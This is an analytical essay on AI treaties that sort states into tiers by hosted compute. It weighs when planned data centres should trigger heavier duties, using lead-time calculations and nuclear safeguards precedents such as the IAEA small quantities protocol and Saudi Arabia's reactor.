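# Moving States to a Higher AI Treaty Tier on the Basis of Planned Compute

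## What a forward-looking trigger is

A forward-looking trigger is a treaty rule that moves a state to a higher tier on evidence of compute it will have, before that compute is running. A tier is a class of states with the same duties, and a state's move to a tier with heavier duties is its graduation. Compute, the processing capacity of chips specialised for AI, is a natural way to sort states in an AI treaty. A state that hosts more compute would report more or admit more inspectors. Evidence of planned compute might be a press release, a building permit, a satellite picture of a construction site or a licence to import chips. As of late 2026, no AI treaty in force has tiers of this kind, so the choice of evidence is still open.

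The best-known treaty with tiers is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, which separates five nuclear-weapon states from all others. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a later test does not move a state into the higher tier. An AI treaty could hardly copy this fixed cutoff, because a country's compute can multiply within a few years.

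A hypothetical treaty has two tiers. States that host fewer than 100,000 top-end AI chips file a yearly return. States that host more must also admit inspectors and report every large training run. Norland hosts 30,000 chips. In March, a foreign company announces a site there for 200,000 more, to open in two years. If the treaty counts only running chips, Norland stays in the lower tier until the site opens, then enters the upper tier with no inspection arrangements in place. If the treaty counts announced chips, Norland must admit inspectors from March, when there is nothing at the new site to inspect. If the company's financing then collapses, Norland will have taken on the upper-tier duties unnecessarily. This is anticipatory misclassification, in which a state is placed in the wrong tier because the forecast of its compute was wrong. A state can also be placed in too low a tier because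 it builds more than was forecast.

### Why compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI agreements published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute also depends on physical chips, which outsiders can find, suppliers can withhold, and inspectors can count. The paper borrows a phrase from earlier work on compute governance to describe these properties, calling compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable."

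*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chip production with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

Alternatives to compute are harder to quantify. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and model architecture is hard to express as a number. PauseAI, a campaign group, included expected capabilities in its proposed threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict.

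Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and the amount needed to reach a given capability falls over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, cites an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, Norland's treaty would have to lower its threshold from 100,000 chips to about 11,000 within two years to catch the same capability. A single invention can have as large an effect. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Some proposals therefore include a regular review of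 the threshold, in one case at a yearly meeting of the parties in Geneva. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws failed or if developers learned to train large models across scattered sites.

The compute in a country also shows what someone there could do, but it is little evidence of what they are doing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* contrasts AI with chemical weapons, noting that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. Placing a state in a high tier because it has a lot of compute is therefore not a finding of guilt, and the tier's duties should be ones that an innocent state can bear.

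### The units, and the present scale

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation of the kind that AI chips perform. Added up over a whole training run, FLOP give the size of the run. FLOP/s, operations per second, give the speed of the machine. The two relate as distance and speed do:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of its nominal speed for 100 days therefore performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model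 of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventeenth as much.

The proposed limits are far lower. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. These limits are consistent with each other, since 16 H100s running at 40% of nominal speed would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. In the other treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, limits start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that little is known about how much training compute is dangerous.

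All these limits apply to a model or a training run. A tier for states needs something different, a measure of what stands in the country, and for that the natural unit is FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, gives these figures for the five largest sites in operation in late 2026:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
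|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

If all of Colossus 2 worked as one cluster, it would finish the hundred-day run in a week. Epoch AI counts it as one data centre, but that doesn't show that it can work as one cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings that are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them.

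All five sites are in the United States, and together they hold more than a quarter of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. Almost any threshold would put the United States in a treaty's top tier without a forecast. A forward-looking trigger is useful for countries that host little compute now but have large sites on the way. Epoch AI also lists two sites in Malaysia. Malaysia is their host state, meaning the state where a cluster is located, regardless of who owns or uses it. Under a treaty that sorts host states into tiers, the chips at those sites count towards Malaysia's tier even if foreign companies rent all of them.

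### From announcement to finished model

A cluster comes into being over a series of milestones, steps that an observer can date. In a typical order they are:

| Milestone | What happens | Rule that would fire |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A company or government names a site and a size | Announcement |
| Land and permits | The developer secures land; authorities approve the project | Permit |
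| Groundbreaking | Earthworks begin, then buildings rise | Visible construction |
| Power connection | The site gets grid power or its own generators | |
| Chip order | The developer contracts for chips | |
| Export licence | The exporting government approves the sale, if it controls such chips | Chip licence or delivery |
| Delivery | The chips arrive | Chip licence or delivery |
| First operation | The chips start work | Operation |
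| Training run | A developer trains a large model, often for months | |
| Finished model | Tests and use reveal what the model can do | Capability trigger |

Projects do not always follow this order. A developer may order chips before construction starts, and large sites open in phases, so one hall can be running before work on the next has begun. A site in the chipmaker's own country needs no export licence.

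Five rules for graduation follow from the table. Under each, a state graduates if the compute it already hosts plus the compute of the new cluster crosses the threshold. The rules differ in when the new cluster starts to count toward the total.

1. Under graduation on announcement, the cluster counts once its developer or a government has publicly committed to it.
2. Under graduation on permit, it counts once the host state's authorities have granted the approval without which building cannot start.
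3. Under graduation on visible construction, it counts once outside observers can see building work on the site.
4. Under graduation on chip licence or delivery, it counts once an exporting government has licensed chips for the site or the chips have arrived, whichever comes first.
5. Under graduation on operation, it counts once the chips run.

The first four are forward-looking triggers. Lead time is the time between the milestone that sets off the trigger and the cluster's first operation. Triggers further down the list give less lead time but rest on better evidence that the cluster will exist. Graduation on operation requires no forecast and gives no lead time. It is the cautious baseline for comparison, and a sceptical state would probably propose it first.

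A capability trigger takes effect even later, once someone has shown that a model has a dangerous ability. It is attractive because it is precise. A state whose clusters only serve chatbots would never move to the higher tier. But Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, controls on training are no longer enough, because anyone who has the model can do harm by running it, and controls on running models are more invasive.

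The tests are also weak. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also relay the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably no help to a bioweapons maker, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. A trigger built on such a test would sometimes move states to a higher tier over models that are not dangerous.

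Capability thresholds do have serious backers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. That may work for a company with its own model on its own machines, but a treaty body would have to judge states whose models it may never have seen. It could observe a building site much more easily than a perplexity score.

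### What exists in late 2026

Existing proposals mostly set tiers for things other than states. One draft in the review by Scholefield and colleagues sets tiers for models, letting only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and nobody train above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set tiers for facilities and want inspectors to visit "top-tier facilities" routinely. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closer to sorting states, since only those that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency could import the most advanced chips. But it sorts them by conduct, so a compliant state would not change tier as its compute grew.

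None of this is law. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest that states begin with confidence-building and transparency measures. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, adopted in 2024, sets out general principles and has no compute tiers.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, come closest to negotiating in their "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other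 to serious incidents. He did not list limits on compute among the dialogue's aims.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. It says Xi called for communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

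The two governments are diverging on chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

A treaty with tiers is not high on anyone's agenda in Washington. Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), sketches domestic legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He supports coordination with China on safety but considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that stricter export controls would give the United States a stronger negotiating position if it "ever does want to push for an AI treaty with China". Trump and Xi are due to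 meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

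## How much warning a treaty needs

A trigger has to fire early enough for someone to act on it. Nuclear negotiators measure this warning as breakout time, which is how long a state would need to go from its permitted position to a prohibited or dangerous capability. If breakout takes a year, inspectors and governments have a year to notice it and respond.

### Breakout time in nuclear agreements

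The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, begins with an amount. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency then estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts. Conversion times guide its timeliness goals, the targets for how soon inspectors should notice that a state has diverted material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary gives these figures:

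| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds or fresh mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For plutonium metal, the detection goal allows inspectors more time than a state is estimated to need to make weapon parts. A state could finish the parts ten days after diverting the metal, and inspectors could notice almost three weeks after that and still meet their target. The agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

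The conversion estimates are pessimistic because they assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process with dummy parts and has built the rest of the bomb.

In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, US negotiators sought to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They had instructions to extend it from a matter of weeks to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). JINSA (2022), a Washington advocacy group critical of the deal, lists four factors that determine breakout time: the stock of enriched uranium, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. The deal limited all four by allowing Iran to keep up to 300 kg of uranium enriched to at most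 3.67% and to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest and least capable type. Because the factors together determine a single time, negotiators could trade one against another, for instance by allowing more uranium in return for fewer centrifuges.

JINSA considers anything under two months dangerous, because the United States and its partners could struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond to it in that time. A one-year target adds a margin of ten months.

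The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that breakout time covers only the production of enough uranium for one bomb. It leaves out the several months or more that Iran would need to build the bomb and fit it to a missile. Iran would also be unlikely to leave the treaty for a single untested weapon. US intelligence thought a "sneak-out" through secret sites was more likely than a breakout at declared ones.

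Breakout time also has to be maintained. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated from Iran's long-term enrichment plan that breakout time would shrink to four months by the deal's thirteenth year as limits on centrifuges expired. But Iran began to breach the limits well before then, in 2019, a year after the United States had withdrawn, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put breakout time at a week or less by November 2024.

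### The lead-time condition

Suppose that Norland's treaty fires on some milestone of the new site. Norland then has to bring the upper tier's duties into force, which means passing laws, admitting inspectors and installing equipment. If Norland later breaks those duties, perhaps by shutting inspectors out of one hall, the other parties have to find out. They then have to respond, for instance by stopping chip deliveries. The trigger is early enough if all of this fits before the cluster starts work:

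lead time ≥ time to bring the new duties into force + time to detect a breach + time to respond

Strictly speaking, the parties also have the time between a cluster's first operation and the completion of a dangerous model. Ignoring this time is cautious, and it is very short for a large cluster.

If the duties take nine months, detection three and the response six (all invented figures), the treaty needs 18 months of warning. The company announced Norland's site two years before it opened, so a trigger based on the announcement would leave six months to spare. If the building permit came eight months after the announcement, a trigger based on the permit would give 16 months of warning, which is two months too short. The drafters would then have to choose an earlier trigger or shorten one of the steps.

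The condition assumes that the breach is visible before the cluster starts running. But a state might comply until the cluster opens and then start a prohibited training run. Detection and response would then have to happen before the run ends, however long the site took to build. Lead time still helps, because it lets inspectors install equipment that could detect the run in hours. Without that equipment, detection might take months.

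Preparation can shorten the time it takes to bring duties into force. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the will. All the strongest nuclear verification systems in Baker's review grew out of weaker ones.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar condition to two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes its research, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after a year of compliance, and 5.74 months after two years. The time shrinks because compute keeps doubling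 every six months while the capability gap stays the same. If cheating began after a year and inspectors took ten months to detect it, they would meet a standard based on the original 12 months, but the follower would already have caught up.

These figures come from a scenario, as Gan makes clear, and several of the inputs are another group's judgments about how AI might develop. But the margin shrinks in any scenario where compute grows and the treaty's response time stays fixed. The treaty text should therefore state the condition, and the number of months should be recalculated at each review.

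In Gan's model, a treaty can also deter breaches that it couldn't reliably stop. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make it unattractive, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Parties that can't tolerate even one breakout therefore need more warning, or better monitoring, than deterrence requires.

### How fast a finished cluster can train

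Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the training compute of GPT-4, and assume that the chips achieve 40% of their nominal speed. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s needs

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Colossus 2 holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, counts each as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that speeds up the arithmetic. The whole site is therefore rated at about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and would finish the same run in about a day. The same calculation for other clusters and runs gives:

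| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 50,500 (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 200,000 (Norland's new site) | 18 hours | 7 days | 73 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |

At 16-bit precision an H100 is about half as fast, and for clusters with a given number of chips the times double.

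Real projects take longer than these figures, each of which is for one uninterrupted run on an entire site and assumes that a network joins all the chips. Before such a run, a developer does many smaller experiments to settle the design, and collects and cleans the data. Afterwards, the developer does post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. All of this needs experienced staff. The cluster may also be needed for other work. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed spends half of its compute on research into stronger models and 5% on safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. With half of Colossus 2, the one-day run takes two days.

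But a determined state could do much of this work in advance. It could hire staff, prepare data and run experiments on smaller clusters while it was still building the large one. The IAEA's pessimistic assumption suits this situation. Inspectors would assume that everything except the large cluster is ready, and count only the time needed for the final run.

Most of the physical warning comes before the chips are switched on, because construction takes much longer than training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre and 12 months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale. Even after a four-month build, a 29-day run makes up only about a fifth of the time from groundbreaking to trained model. If a site with the computing speed of Colossus 2 took a year to build, the run would add one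 day.

### How much warning recent proposals ask for

Some advocates of a pause in AI development want to copy the Iran deal's method with a longer target breakout time of two to three years. Breakout would end when AI could improve itself without human help, or could help someone carry out a biological attack. The advocates start from a minimum of one year, because governments react slowly and many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year, and then add a margin for error. If breakout time is overestimated by a factor of three, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target leaves four months.

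The margin is the stronger part of this argument. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about three, because better models speed up the research. A forecaster who watched the first half and expected the second to take as long would overestimate its length by a factor of about five.

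The one-year minimum is less well supported, because governments can hold emergency meetings. The target is also hard to meet now, since the same advocates believe that self-improving AI may be only one or two years away. They accept that their plan might require developers to destroy some of today's most capable models. A three-year lead time for clusters would already have been impossible to meet on the day of Norland's announcement. A treaty with that requirement would have to act on unpublished plans or limit how fast states could build.

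Finke recommends a much shorter period, four months, for a different purpose, which is the notice a state should give before withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. Finke argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest completed build took about four months. That is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements, so most of them require longer.

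The number can't be carried over to graduation. In Finke's argument, the fastest build limits how long the notice period can be, because with a longer period a member could still be bound by the cap when the rival's site opened. For graduation, a faster build means the trigger should come earlier. If builders can finish a site in four months, a trigger at groundbreaking leaves a total of four months for new duties, detection and response. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the growth of compute in outside countries. A forward-looking trigger requires predicting compute growth, at least among the treaty's own members.

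Scher and colleagues would require 12 months before a withdrawal takes effect. During that year the departing state would have to give up its covered chip clusters under supervision, so that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Unlike Finke's four months, which protects the state that wants to leave, this period protects the states that remain, which is closer to what a tiered treaty needs.

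Deciding how much warning a treaty needs is partly a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to detect a hidden training run, but the parties still have to decide how often they are willing to miss one.

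### The case for waiting until the capability exists

A sceptical state could point out that an empty building and uninstalled chips cannot train a model, and that many clusters will never train a large one because their owners want them to answer users' queries. It could also argue that the treaty doesn't need months to bring new duties into force. States could agree on the upper tier's duties when they join, pass the necessary laws then, and keep inspectors on call. The duties would start on the day the cluster opened, so no state would have duties for a site that never opened.

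Early inspections could also help a state's rivals. Daley warns that a rival could learn from the data a state hands over to prove its compliance how quickly that state could mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are. A state has little reason to reveal this for machines it has only planned.

The parties should agree duties in advance whichever trigger the treaty uses, but this removes only part of the delay. They must still detect a breach and respond before a training run ends, and whether they can do so depends on the size of the cluster. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasts almost five months, so parties with good monitoring could safely wait until such a cluster opened. At Norland's new site the same run lasts a week, which is very little time for several governments to confirm a breach, consult each other and act.

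A capability trigger would come even later. Daley writes that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Monitoring during the run can still give warning, but only if the equipment is already in place.

Knowing that a cluster serves users is only partly reassuring because, according to Epoch AI, developers may use the same data centre to experiment on, train and deploy models. If the site has a network fast enough for large training runs, its owner can move chips from serving to training without building or importing anything. Satellite images and customs records would show nothing new, so treaty members who waited for the change of use would have no physical warning of it.

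Some checks are also easier to make before a site is finished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking that builders have not included hidden rooms for undeclared chips, an idea it takes from other fields of arms control. Inspectors can do this more easily while the walls are still open. Nuclear safeguards likewise require a state to submit preliminary design information once it has decided to build a facility.

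The sceptic's argument is strongest against heavy early duties. A wrong forecast does less harm if a state only has to open a construction site to a few visits, which is much less burdensome than handing over records of its computing.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The Iran deal dealt with one country's declared uranium, and the parties knew roughly how much of it would make a bomb. An AI treaty would have to start with millions of chips already in use. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A single cluster with one percent of that compute would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

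Some of these chips are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to hide them. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish the 10²⁶ run in about two weeks.

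A trigger based on new construction would miss a state that assembled a large cluster from old chips in an existing warehouse. Early nuclear safeguards similarly concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, as Baker recounts, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In IAEA terms, a chip in a working cluster is more like plutonium metal than low-enriched uranium, because its owner could put it to a prohibited use within days. An AI treaty would need an inventory of existing chips before it could rely much on its lead times.

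Rented compute causes a different problem because a developer can train a model on chips in another country, whereas Iran's centrifuges were in Iran. A cluster's owner and user can already differ within the United States, where Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. If a company from a third country rented Norland's new site, Norland would move to the higher tier, while the country that gained the capability might host no large cluster. That country's breakout time would depend on how much compute it could rent, and how soon. Renting also helps a treaty in one way, because a cooperative host can respond to a breach quickly by cutting off the tenant. This would work less well if the tenant split its training across smaller clusters in several countries.

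Progress in algorithms shortens breakout time even if nobody adds a chip. By contrast, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, the same as in 2001. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 29 days on a 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster would take less than ten days on the same cluster a year later. Clusters are also growing, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends continued, the time to reach a given capability at the world's largest site would fall about tenfold each year. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using extra computing while they answer questions, which requires no new training run that a treaty could count.

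There is also no agreed significant quantity for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only four set thresholds. These four would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of them combine a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP with a cap on cluster speed, which together imply a breakout time. At 40% of nominal speed, a cluster at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need about 290 days to reach the limit, and one at the cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s proposed by Miotti and colleagues would need almost eight years.

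This disagreement matters little for the largest sites. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a quarter of an hour and 10²⁷ in ten days, so a response that takes months would be too late in either case. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need a day and a half for 10²⁴ FLOP and four years for 10²⁷. The parties can't tell whether they need a forward-looking trigger for clusters of that size until they agree on how much compute is dangerous.

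## Earlier treaties whose duties begin when a facility is planned

The negotiators of several older agreements had to decide what an unfinished reactor, factory or submarine should count for:

| Rule | Event that matters | Who reports it | Unfinished capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small quantities protocol, 1974 text | Nuclear material enters a facility | The state, six months ahead | Exempt |
| Small quantities protocol, 2005 text | The state decides to build a facility | The state | Caught |
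| Code 3.1, old version | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | The state | Exempt until then |
| Code 3.1, modified version | The state decides to build a facility | The state | Caught |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(6) | Construction or contract before 16 September 1987 | The state | Added to the state's allowance |
| SALT I | Construction under way on 26 May 1972 | Nobody; each side watches the other | Counted, but allowed |

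### The small quantities protocol

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check all their nuclear material. For the many states that have hardly any, the small quantities protocol suspends most of the agreement's detailed duties. This protocol is the closest precedent for a lower tier. A state with the protocol has already accepted the full duties, so they don't have to be renegotiated when it no longer qualifies for the exemption.

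Under the 1974 text, a state kept the protocol, and most safeguards were "held in abeyance", as long as it met two conditions. Its stocks had to stay below fixed limits, such as 1 kg of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and it could not have "nuclear material in a facility", such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. The second condition is close to a rule that moves a state up a tier when a facility starts operating. A state could build an entire reactor and stay in the lower tier until the fuel arrived, provided that it told the IAEA six months before.

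The text had faults besides its late trigger. It suspended the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency therefore could not tell whether a state had a secret stockpile. As VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, points out, this meant it could not verify that the state qualified for the exemption.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, asked the agency's Board of Governors to either abolish the protocols or rewrite them. The agency preferred abolition, which would have put all states with comprehensive agreements under the same reporting and inspection rules, according to UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025). In September 2005, the Board chose to rewrite the protocols.

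Under the revised text, the exemption ends once a state "has taken the decision to construct or authorize construction of a facility", and the state must notify the IAEA as soon as it has decided. The Board also restored some duties for states in the lower tier. A state with the revised protocol must declare its nuclear material at the outset, even if it has none, and the IAEA can send inspectors to check the declaration, though routine inspections remain suspended.

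These minimum duties matter as much as the earlier trigger. If the Board had changed only the trigger, a state could have decided to build a reactor, told no one, and stayed exempt from the inspections that might have revealed the plan. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its lower tier had no checks, because the other parties would have to rely on the state itself to report when it should move to the higher tier.

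The revised text did not bind states that already had the original until each agreed to the change in an exchange of letters with the IAEA. In 2020, 15 years after the Board's decision, 31 states still had the original text, according to Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* (2020). The most recent full count, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), shows that 86 states had a protocol in operation on the revised text and 13 on the original on 30 June 2025. These figures exclude three further protocols.

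The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for the holdouts, so it does not vouch for them. In June 2026 the EU (2026) again urged them to update or give up their protocols, without saying how many were left. The pressure has worked slowly, and it might work less well on a state that wanted to hide something. An AI treaty that first moved states to a higher tier when a facility began operating, and planned to adopt an earlier trigger in the future, could get stuck in the same way unless its text let the parties change the trigger for everyone at once.

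The IAEA also varies its inspection effort by degrees among states with full safeguards. Its analysts estimate how long each state would need to acquire material for a weapon along each technically possible path, including the time to process material in undeclared plants that might not exist yet. The agency calls a path near-term if it would take two years or less and long-term if it would take five years or more, and it puts more effort into the short ones. By mid-2025 it had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states. Their legal duties stay the same, so a wrong estimate leads to a few inspections too many or too few, which is a much milder error than placing a state in the wrong tier.

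### Saudi Arabia's reactor

Saudi Arabia was the last state to get a protocol under the original rules. It asked for one on 9 March 2005, when the IAEA was already considering abolishing such protocols, according to Business Recorder's *Saudi Arabia ready to sign key nuclear safeguards pacts* (2005). Western governments objected. The United States suggested that the Saudis promise to adopt a stricter text once it was ready, or wait for it, a State Department official told PBS (2005). The kingdom said that it had no significant stocks of nuclear material, and so it met the existing conditions. According to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), the Board approved the agreement and its protocol on 16 June 2005, and Saudi Arabia signed them the same day. The Board adopted the revised text three months later.

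In 2014 Saudi Arabia told the IAEA that it planned a research reactor, according to The News' *IAEA asks Saudi Arabia for safeguards on first nuclear reactor*. An Argentine company designed it, and by 2020 it was under construction in Riyadh. The IAEA encouraged Saudi Arabia to accept full safeguards, but neither the plan nor the construction affected the protocol, so the agency had no right to insist until fuel was due to enter the reactor.

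On 25 September 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom had decided to rescind the protocol. Henderson (2023), in *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections*, noted that the minister gave no date and that the reactor was expected to start soon. Saudi Arabia formally requested the rescission in July 2024. VOA's *Saudi Arabia plans to allow tougher nuclear oversight by IAEA this year* (2024) reported that in September the kingdom still had not started the reactor, so the protocol still applied. The rescission took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA.

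Under the revised text, the exemption would have ended no later than the start of construction, more than four years before it actually ended. If the 2014 notice already reflected a decision to build, it would have ended about ten years earlier. The original text allowed this long delay even though Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol before the fuel would have required it to.

The case is weaker evidence that states will graduate voluntarily. Saudi Arabia wanted American civil nuclear technology as part of a deal to normalise relations with Israel, and Henderson reads the announcement as a concession in those talks. Few states would have such a strong reason to volunteer. The exemption would also have ended soon anyway, because the reactor was nearly finished.

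This is a rare case where the dates show how long graduation takes. Saudi Arabia, a rich and apparently willing state, took 15 months from the announcement to the start of full safeguards. The lead-time condition counts this as the time to bring the new duties into force, which the earlier example assumed would take nine months. Some of the 15 months may have been diplomatic delay, since Saudi Arabia did not file its request until ten months had passed. But the minister had also said that the kingdom still had to set up "the necessary mechanisms", and UNIDIR expects other states that give up the protocol to need a safeguards authority and trained staff. Norland would need a similar authority and staff for AI chips.

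### Code 3.1 and the decision to build

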